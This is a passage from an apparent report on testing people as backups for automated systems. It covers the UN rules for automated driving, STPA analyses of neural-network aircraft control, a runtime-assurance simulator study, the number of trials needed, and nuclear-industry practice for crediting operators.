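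The system also has to check that a driver is available. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt, the car issues a transition demand. The car must also have detected at least two different signs of availability, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls, within the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it gives a warning, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. These checks should catch most sleeping drivers, but a driver absorbed in reading also blinks and could pass them without knowing anything about the traffic.

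When a driver takes the wheel in response to a demand, the system must confirm that the driver is attentive, for example by checking where they are looking, before it switches off. It must also suspend any entertainment on the car's screens, but it can't do the same to a phone in the driver's hand. Handheld devices added more than a second to response times in the pooled experiments.

The driver does not have to deal with sudden dangers. If a slower vehicle cuts in, the original regulation requires the car to avoid a collision as long as the time to impact is more than

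*v*/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. This is the earlier stopping condition divided by speed, with braking at 6 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.35 seconds. If the car is closing at 10 metres per second, it must cope with a gap of only 12 metres, which leaves 1.2 seconds. Nobody who was reading a moment earlier could do that. The regulation therefore gives the most urgent cases to the machine and asks the person to handle only those that can wait ten seconds, which is the reverse of Uber's arrangement in Tempe.

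The automatic stop also means that designers do not have to plan for the very slowest responses. The pooled experiments suggest that about 200 drivers in 100,000 would not respond within ten seconds. As a hypothetical example, if one automatic stop in a hundred ended in a crash, those drivers would have two crashes. If one in a thousand of the other drivers took over and then crashed because of a mistake, that would add about 100 more. The example illustrates the main weakness of the design, which is that the automatic manoeuvre protects drivers who do nothing but not a driver who cancels it by grabbing the wheel after nine seconds and then misjudges the traffic.

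### The 2026 rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. They take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). The same technical requirements appear in UN Regulation 185, for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and in a global technical regulation that other countries can write into their own law. Regulation 185 covers cars, buses and lorries, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

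AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that the rules distinguish automated features that need a *fallback user*, a person who takes over on request, from those that must work without one. A feature that needs a fallback user must verify that the person is ready before it transfers control. If nobody is available or the person doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a *mitigated risk condition*, a safe and controlled state. Regulation 157's manoeuvre is meant to achieve the same outcome.

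Either kind of feature must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human, and the manufacturer must show this in a *safety case*, a documented argument backed by evidence. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says that a draft from before the adoption set no objective, quantitative performance requirements. Much therefore depends on how strictly authorities examine a manufacturer's claim that its fallback users will be ready. A safety case could fit the planned use better than a uniform ten seconds, but it could also rest on an optimistic assumption like the one Boeing made about pilots.

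The drafters were still working on the fallback shortly before adoption. In April, experts recommended deleting an explanation of how the two kinds of feature might differ in reaching a mitigated risk condition. They had not fully explored those differences and left them to the next phase of work, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A May proposal listed there specified that gaze must be on an area relevant to the driving task and set the fallback deceleration at 4 metres per second squared.

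Draft guidance also covers instructions from a police officer or someone else directing traffic, which are hard for machines to handle. A feature with a fallback user may hand control to that user, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers may also rely on remote staff or let the officer drive the vehicle, so a driverless car may still need a person, though not necessarily in the driver's seat.

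Cars with eyes-off driving had made little progress by early 2026. Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022 for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h, and later raised the limit to 95 km/h. In January 2026 it left the system out of its revised S-Class because demand was weak and costs were high. China issued its first permits for two such models in December 2025, limited them to 50 and 80 km/h on designated roads, and began with fleet trials instead of private sales. It is now preparing mandatory standards for both kinds of automation, with more training for users, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). Most automated driving in private cars is still driver assistance, and the UN rules for it hold the driver responsible and require constant monitoring.

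Because sales have been weak, few people have answered a transition demand on an ordinary drive. The ten-second rule has therefore been tested on the road much less than its place in international law might suggest, but the weak sales don't show that the fallback design is unsafe.

### Why keep a person

An automatic layer covers only hazards that its designers foresaw. The study of aviation incidents described earlier found many malfunctions for which the pilots had no checklist, and an automatic system would have had no programmed response to them either. Designers can learn from what people improvise. Hook and Skoog list an automatic forced-landing function and, alongside it, refer to the airliner that Chesley Sullenberger landed on the Hudson River in 2009 after birds disabled both engines. A pilot had to think of using the river then, but software can now attempt something similar.

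Stopping or pulling over can also be dangerous. A car stopped in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and Waymo's stopped cars obstructed other traffic during the San Francisco power cut. In the same city in October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The driverless car hit her and stopped, but its software misjudged the collision and then pulled the car over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally a sensible minimal risk manoeuvre, but a driver who had felt the impact would probably have stayed put and got out to look.

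These examples support having a human somewhere in the system, but not all of them support having one on standby at the controls. Cruise's car needed better information about what was beneath it before it moved again, and a remote worker with the same cameras might have missed the pedestrian too. People improvise best when they have time and know what has been happening. Both pilots of the Hudson flight were already flying the aircraft when the birds struck, and the flight lasted more than three minutes after that.

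### Blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019) that people who supervise automation can be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France 447. Design and training also contributed to both accidents, but much of the public criticism was directed at the operators.

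After the Tempe crash, prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had been watching a show on her phone, so the case doesn't show that an innocent operator took the blame. Elish's point still holds, because an operator who is at fault can still be blamed out of proportion to the control she had.

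A human backup in name only can also do harm before any accident. Designers have less reason to prevent failures if the safety assessment counts on a person to catch them, as with Boeing's reliance on one sensor and Uber's suppressed braking. Elish's argument draws on a few selected cases, so it can't establish how often this happens. It also doesn't require designers to remove the person. A company could keep a human backup, accept responsibility for the whole system, and count on the human in the safety assessment only as far as tests justify.

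The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, also argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while the automation is driving. That still leaves room for dispute over who is liable in the seconds around a handover, where good records matter most. Consumer Reports (2026), in comments to the US road safety agency, asks that crash reports state whether the system requested a takeover, began an automatic stop or used remote help. It also wants companies to disclose how far their cars have driven, since crash counts mean little without mileage. Under the May proposal for the UN rules, images would be recorded from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. Those images would miss the start of a ten-second transition, so investigators would also need a log of when the takeover demand began.

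### When a human override helps

Whether a person should be able to cancel an automatic recovery depends on how often the person and the automatic layer are each right. Suppose the layer makes the right move in 99 of 100 activations. A person who corrects half of its mistakes prevents 0.5 failures per 100 activations, but causes about two by wrongly cancelling 2% of the correct recoveries. The override then makes the system less safe, and would make it safer only if wrong cancellations fell below about 0.5% of correct recoveries. If the layer were right in only 80 of 100 activations, the same person would prevent ten failures and cause 1.6.

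The automatic layer should therefore act first when seconds matter, the hazard is well defined and one manoeuvre is nearly always safe. A person is more useful when the situation is unusual, stopping is risky and there are minutes to understand what is happening, provided the person has information the machine lacks. Where neither can recover reliably, a nominal backup won't help, and the coverage rule in F3269 excludes those conditions from the system's permitted use.

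For the cargo helicopter, this is a reason to make the climb away from the ridge automatic and call the operator once the aircraft is hovering safely. The operator should still be able to interrupt the climb, since the terrain map could be wrong or another aircraft could be overhead. But interrupting it should take a deliberate action, so that a startled operator who grabs the stick doesn't cancel it by accident.

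## Testing the human within the concept of employment

Testers can evaluate a human backup only by testing particular people in a particular job, so someone has to describe that job in enough detail to test it. According to the Department of Defense, a concept of employment is the most specific type of military concept, detailed enough to inform a programme's requirements. The department's ethical principles for AI also require "explicit, well-defined uses", with testing inside those uses. A statement that "an operator will monitor the aircraft and intervene as necessary" is far too vague to meet these standards.

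### What the concept has to state

For the uncrewed cargo helicopter, a testable concept might contain these invented entries.

| Entry | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Army specialist, not a qualified pilot | Skill in recovering the aircraft |
| Training | Six weeks, then a refresher every three months | Skill, and experience of failures |
| Duty period | Midnight to 06:00, three flights, at most four nights in a row | Sleepiness and passive fatigue |
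| Other duties | Paperwork between flights, none during them | Attention |
| Alerts | Two or three false ones a night, a real one about every fourth night | Trust in the monitor |
| Systems per operator | One helicopter | Waiting time |
| Data link | Delay under 0.3 seconds each way; the aircraft hovers if the link fails | Time needed, and quality of control |
| Automatic protection | Climbs away from terrain and hovers before calling the operator | Time available |
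| Time available | Ten minutes after a terrain climb; 20 seconds after a partial loss of engine power | Deadline for each hazard |

The last entry needs a separate time for each hazard, because an operator may have ten minutes in one emergency and only 20 seconds in another. It should give the shortest credible time as well as the typical one.

### Why results do not carry over

Changing any of these entries can alter the time needed, the time available or the operator's judgement, and the combined effect of several changes may differ from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose operators fail in 1% of takeovers by day with one helicopter, 2% by night with one, and 2% by day with four. These results do not establish the failure rate for four helicopters at night. It might be 3% or 4%, or much higher if a sleepy operator loses track of which aircraft needs help.

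Testing every combination is impossible, because even two settings for each of the nine entries give 512. Testers can instead fix most entries and test the worst combination the concept permits, but they have to identify it. Four helicopters in a squall are worse for workload, but one helicopter on a calm night may be worse for attention, so a sensible programme tests both.

### Before anyone chooses a model

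The Department of Defense lists a human factors evaluation of the concept among three feasibility checks that can come before the formal comparison of alternatives. The other two test whether enough training data exist and whether the platform can supply the necessary power, cooling and computing. The department says inadequate feasibility assessments have led to some of its costliest acquisition failures.

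Testers can assess operators early because much of an operator's performance doesn't depend on the model. An operator is equally sleepy at five in the morning whichever neural network is flying. Experimenters can replace the model with a scripted autopilot, or with a hidden person who flies the simulated helicopter, and stage the failures themselves. If operators can't recover the aircraft on the third flight, the army can change the roster or add an automatic hover before it has paid for a design that assumes they can.

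Early trials can also supply requirements for the software. The department gives the example of a chemical-attack detector whose developers are rewarded only for catching attacks. Training then increases false alarms, possibly until the detector is unusable. If trials show how many false alerts a night an operator can handle without starting to ignore them, the safety monitor's specification can include that number.

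A scripted autopilot fails only in ways somebody thought of, so testers have to repeat the key trials with the real model. The department expects the system and its concept of employment to change together during development, so early results also need rechecking whenever either changes.

### Looking for unsafe handovers

Before running trials, testers need to know how a handover could go wrong. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), treats accidents as failures of control, not only of parts. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw one diagram of the people and software that control each process and the feedback each controller gets.

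For every command in the diagram, the analysts look for *unsafe control actions*. They ask when it would be hazardous to give the command, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to continue it for too long or stop it too soon. Then they work out why a controller might do any of these things. An analysis of the helicopter operator's command to take control might produce the following.

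| Unsafe control action | Possible cause | Trial to run |
|---|---|---|
| Operator does not take over as the aircraft drifts towards a ridge | Display still shows the automatic protection as active | Disable the protection without an alert |
| Operator takes over during a correct automatic climb | Climb begins before any message explains it | Stage a correct climb that looks alarming |
| Operator takes over too late | Paperwork has run on into the flight | Start the drift while the operator is writing |
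| Operator gives control back too soon | Alert clears although its cause remains | Let the fault return a minute later |

The method can find accidents in which no component fails. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes an uncrewed aircraft coming in to land with little fuel. Its software has no wind measurement from the landing site, so it infers a strong crosswind from the aircraft's sideways slip at altitude and abandons the landing. The remote operator has heard from the ground that the crosswind is acceptable and expects the aircraft to land. The operator may request another landing, which the software will abandon again, and the command that would force the aircraft to land comes late. Separate tests of the operator and the software could miss this problem, because each responds reasonably to the information available.

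Ryan Bowers, of the US Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron, and John Thomas, of MIT, applied STPA to a real test. Neural networks first flew the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet, in July 2023, on a three-hour flight over a Florida test range, according to ASDNews' *AFRL AI Agents Successfully Pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie Uncrewed Jet Aircraft* (2023). The aircraft's own computer capped the networks' commands and switched the networks off if speed or altitude left set limits. An automatic manoeuvre then levelled the aircraft before the remote pilot got control. The pilot could also switch the networks off at any time.

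The analysts assumed that the networks could do anything at any moment and asked whether the protections around them would cope. They found three main weaknesses:

- The caps limited the size of each command but not unsafe combinations of commands, or a series of commands that made the aircraft swing more and more widely.
- Nobody could easily change the limits for the automatic switch-off, so the team could not test it without flying up to the real limits.
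- The remote pilot had no direct indication of what the networks were doing. The display showed whether "autonomy mode" was on, but the mode could be on while the networks were not in control.

The last weakness would make it harder for even a rested, attentive pilot to take over, and a reaction-time test might never reveal it. Bowers and Thomas recommended an unambiguous display of the networks' status. But the design was already fixed, so the team had to manage some of the problems through test procedures, which Bowers and Thomas describe as heavy-handed. A procedure also gives the pilot one more thing to remember in an emergency. Bowers and Thomas recommend using the method during design and allowing at least five days for a detailed analysis.

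*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) examines a hypothetical flight test, with a safety pilot on board, in which a neural network steers one aircraft into formation with another. A filter adjusts the network's commands to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside its airspace. A separate monitor hands control to the safety pilot if the aircraft leaves its permitted flight envelope. The pilot also backs up the filter, and the analysis treats the pilot as a third, "nondeterministic" runtime assurance system.

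The analysis added feedback that the first design lacked, such as the network's status and which controller the switch had selected. It also lists a distracted, overloaded, disoriented or unconscious pilot as a common cause of five of the six hazards, all except the loss of test data. Yet if the filter fails, control switches automatically to that same pilot. Hobbs and colleagues also assume that the pilots or the ground crew will detect any conditions outside those planned. That may be reasonable for a briefed crew flying by day in clear weather, but testers should check such an assumption in a trial.

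STPA doesn't estimate how likely any of its scenarios are, and nobody can prove that a list of them is complete. Neither analysis compares its findings with those of another method applied to the same test. Thomas is also one of STPA's leading developers, so his favourable assessment of the method is not independent.

### Trials with representative operators

The people in a trial should resemble those who will do the job. The Department of Defense wants testers to evaluate training with representative personnel, and warns against using engineers, contractors or "golden" crews. It also recommends measuring workload in abnormal conditions, and situation awareness by some means other than asking people how aware they feel. Its September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems adds that tests should cover different levels of stress, workload and fatigue. When a person supervises the system, testers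 should check whether the system detects a problem and alerts the person, and whether the person then responds effectively.

For the helicopter, a trial could follow these steps:

1. Recruit operators from the units that will use the helicopter, and give them the planned training and no more.
2. Put them on the planned roster and record how much they sleep, instead of sending them to the simulator well rested.
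3. Tell them that failures may occur during the study, but not which ones or when. Run most sessions without any.
4. Stage the failure on the third flight, with every alarm and false reading that the real fault would cause.
5. Continue until the aircraft is stable in a safe state or has crashed.
6. Record when the alert began, when the operator first looked, acted and acted correctly, and when the recovery was complete. Count needless takeovers as well.

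Testers have to define success before they begin. If a session ends after 60 seconds without a response, the analyst should record a failure and a time of "more than 60 seconds", and use statistical methods that can handle incomplete times.

A test can cover only a few of the situations that operators will meet, so the Department of Defense wants to know whether they made good decisions for valid reasons, as well as what the outcomes were. An operator who climbs away from a ridge because they misread a fuel warning has avoided a crash by luck, and may crash next time. Eye tracking and an interview straight after the session can help to show why operators acted as they did, although people's memories of their reasons are unreliable.

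### An experiment with runtime assurance

A simulator study at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested people alongside a runtime assurance system that sometimes failed. In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues asked people who were not professional pilots to identify ships from a patrol aircraft while an automated pilot flew it. Enemy ships damaged the aircraft if it came within range. In the basic mode, the participant had to steer the automated pilot around them. In another mode, a filter on the automated pilot's commands kept the aircraft out of range.

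*Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, the companion paper by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, gives the full design. The analysis covers 27 people, who each flew eight scenarios, using each of four automation modes under a light workload (ten ships moving at 5 knots) and a heavy one (twenty ships at 15 knots). The order of the scenarios varied systematically so that practice and tiredness would not favour one mode.

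The filter reduced damage considerably when there were many ships. But sometimes the ships' danger zones overlapped and no safe command existed. The filter then failed without warning, and the aircraft flew on into range. Participants had to take over unprompted when they were busiest, and those who didn't reroute the aircraft by hand took damage.

After each flight, participants answered a question about the situation. Under the light workload of ten ships, the filter made no difference to their scores. Under the heavy workload, 70.3% (19 of 27) answered correctly in the basic mode and 44.4% (12 of 27) with the filter. A tester who had used only the light workload would have concluded that the filter did not affect awareness. Tracking gaze would not have revealed the difference either, because participants looked at the control station just as much with the filter as without it.

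The drop may be smaller than it looks, because the questions differed. In the examples Agbeyibor and colleagues give for the heavy workload, people in the basic mode had to say how many red ships had appeared, while people with the filter had to name the emptiest quarter of the search area. The question about the search area could be harder.

The filter also made results more consistent. The middle half of the overall scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, spanned 0.163 in the basic mode and 0.057 with the filter. That measure leaves out the worst quarter of scores, so it can't support Agbeyibor and colleagues' conclusion that the more consistent results assure a minimum standard even from the least skilled operator. They omit five extreme values from their plot of damage with the filter, which shows another five outliers that came from filter failures. Anyone assessing a human backup would want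 to examine those ten cases first.

The study compared modes of automation and was not meant to certify anyone as a backup. The filter failures arose by chance from the ships' movements, and neither paper reports how many people rerouted the aircraft in time. People who had seen the filter fail said they trusted it less afterwards, so a second failure would not have tested the same thing. A certification trial could stage one such failure per person, late in a long watch, and time the recovery.

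### How many trials

Suppose that every operator in a trial succeeds. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because a small sample can easily miss rare failures. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of *p* or more with 95% confidence, that chance has to be at most 5%, so

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
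|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

An experiment with 27 people and no failures could rule out only failure rates above about 10.5%. Showing that the rate is below the 0.1% limit that Sherry and Bashatah proposed for procedures would take nearly 3,000 failure-free trials for each hazard.

These are minimum numbers, and a good system may need more. If operators fail in 0.5% of takeovers, half the permitted 1%, a run of 299 trials will contain at least one failure 78% of the time. Testers should decide in advance how many failures they will accept and how many trials that requires. If they keep adding trials until the results pass, the 95% confidence no longer holds.

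The trials also have to be independent, so ten trials with each of 30 operators are not equivalent to 300 trials with different people. Suppose that one operator in twenty always fails and the rest never do. The true failure rate is then 5%, but a random group of 30 has about a 21% chance of containing no operator who fails. In that case all 300 trials would succeed, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the rate was below 1%.

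Repeating a failure also makes it less surprising to the operator. If only an operator's first encounter with a failure counts, 299 trials of that failure need 299 operators, which may be more than the army will ever employ on the helicopter. Sessions without failures add to the time required. If one night in five includes a failure, 299 failures take 1,495 nights, or nearly six years in a simulator that runs five nights a week.

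Measuring response times, and not only success or failure, can reduce the number of operators a trial needs. Suppose a trial with 30 operators yields the same lognormal curve as the worked example of the automated car, where 8 seconds covered 99% of drivers. To be 95% confident of covering 99% of operators despite the small sample, a designer would need to allow about 11.6 seconds. This reduction depends on the assumed curve, and 30 measurements can hardly check whether the curve is right for the slowest 1%.

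Asking less of the human is usually a better way to reduce the number of trials. Suppose the helicopter needs a recovery once every 1,000 hours and the army will accept one failed recovery per 100,000 hours. If the operator handles every case, the failure rate has to be below 1%, which takes 299 faultless trials to show. If an automatic alternate resolves nine cases in ten, the operator may fail in 10% of the rest, and 29 faultless trials are enough, but they have to test the hard cases left to the operator. The Department of Defense asks testers to warn developers early about the cost of testing a planned runtime assurance design, and testers can do this calculation from the concept of employment alone.

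No number of trials can show that "no human factors issues" exist. At best, a tester can state with, say, 95% confidence that representative operators on the third night flight fail to recover from a partial loss of engine power in fewer than 5% of cases. A decision-maker can then judge whether 5% is acceptable for a hazard this rare.

### How nuclear regulators credit operators

Nuclear regulators have long had to decide when a person may count as a backup. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may allow a plant to rely on operators to act by hand if a software fault shared by several channels disables the reactor's digital protection system. The applicant must show that the time available exceeds the time the crew needs, with a margin. Applicants first estimate both times by analysis, then check them in walk-throughs or simple simulations, and then validate them with real crews in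 a full simulator. They must also keep the result valid as the plant, its procedures and its training change.

NUREG-1852, the NRC's 2007 guidance on manual actions during fires, distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action is feasible if a crew can demonstrate it within the time available. To be reliable, it also needs enough spare time to cover conditions that the demonstration could not reproduce, such as smoke, and differences between crews. The American Nuclear Society's standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 gives minimum response times, in minutes, for designers to assume. If a response is needed sooner, the design needs to make it automatic.

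A time margin partly makes up for trials that are impractical to run. With the lognormal response times above, about 8% of responses would be too late if the operator were allowed twice the median time, and about 0.3% if allowed four times the median. A generous margin also protects against a modest error in the estimated median. After the automatic climb, the helicopter operator has ten minutes to make a decision that might take one. If trial recoveries from a partial loss of engine power take up to 15 of the 20 seconds available, the action is feasible, but a nuclear reviewer would probably not call it reliable.

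Nuclear plants also have other advantages. Their operators work in licensed crews, follow written procedures and return to the simulator regularly. A lone operator on a night shift has less support, so copying the nuclear rule without these other practices would give weaker protection.

### Human reliability analysis

When there are too few trials to measure how often people fail, analysts can estimate the probability with *human reliability analysis*. They break a task into steps, give each a basic error probability and adjust it for conditions such as stress, training and display quality. SPAR-H, a fairly simple method that the NRC published in 2005, starts with an error probability of 0.01 for a diagnosis and 0.001 for an action. It multiplies the probability of a wrong diagnosis by 10 if time is barely adequate, and by 5 if the person's fitness is degraded, which can include fatigue.

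For the helicopter operator on the third flight, that gives a 50% chance of a wrong diagnosis (0.01 × 10 × 5). If the analyst judged the time to be adequate, that single judgement would lower the chance tenfold, to 5%.

The analysis is also useful for checking claims about a second person. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the NRC gives formulas for people whose errors are linked. If two watchers each miss one problem in 100 and their errors are independent, both miss one in 10,000. With a moderate link, the chance that the second misses a problem the first has missed is (1 + 6*p*)/7, where *p* is the second watcher's usual failure rate. That is about 15%, so both miss about 15 in 10,000. With a strong link, the chance is (1 + *p*)/2, or about 50%, so both miss about 50 in 10,000 and the second watcher only halves the risk.

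Many of the basic probabilities rest on expert judgement, or on experience of people following procedures in control rooms. An international study compared analysts' predictions with the performance of real crews in a simulator at Halden in Norway, and found that estimates for the same action could differ widely. Estimates for someone supervising a neural network are probably no more accurate, because that job has far less history. The method is better for ranking scenarios than for showing that a failure rate is below 1%. Testers can use the ranking to choose the worst scenarios for their few surprise trials.

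### After the system enters service

Operators behave differently once the job becomes routine. The Department of Defense notes that people often become less engaged in their work as AI takes over tasks, and recommends considering whether to evaluate both the system and its users after fielding. Training should also continue, and should keep up with any changes in the system's behaviour.

The unit can begin by checking whether it still uses the helicopter as the concept describes. It can use logs to find the real length of shifts, the number of aircraft per operator, the link delay and the number of alerts each night. It can also use them to trace each takeover from alert to recovery, including those that ended well only because conditions were mild.

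The unit also needs a rule for when to act. Suppose the permitted failure rate is 1% of takeovers and the unit reviews its last 100. At that rate, four or more failures would occur less than 2% of the time, so four would be a good reason to restrict flying and investigate. But if the true rate had risen to 5%, the rule would miss the change about a quarter of the time. Each serious failure or near miss needs its own investigation, however few failures there have been.

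Real takeovers may be too rare for such a review. Airport screeners also rarely see real weapons, so airport security inserts fictional images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags and tells the screener afterwards. An army could similarly stage unannounced alerts for helicopter operators, for example while the aircraft is hovering safely. With 50 operators and one drill each a month, it would collect 299 responses within six months.

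Regular drills also lessen the problem of repeated trials losing their surprise. If drills are a permanent part of the concept of employment, operators expect an occasional alert in ordinary work as well as in tests, so a repeated trial better represents the real job. The drills must not lead operators to treat a real alert as another exercise, and they can't show how people will handle a failure that nobody has thought to stage. Repeated responses from the same 50 operators would also still not be fully independent.

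Some changes should prompt new trials even if no operator has failed. Obvious examples are new sensors, a different roster or a second aircraft per operator. A software update that cuts alerts from two a night to one a month is easier to overlook. The update may improve the software, but it also gives operators a quieter job than the one the testers evaluated.
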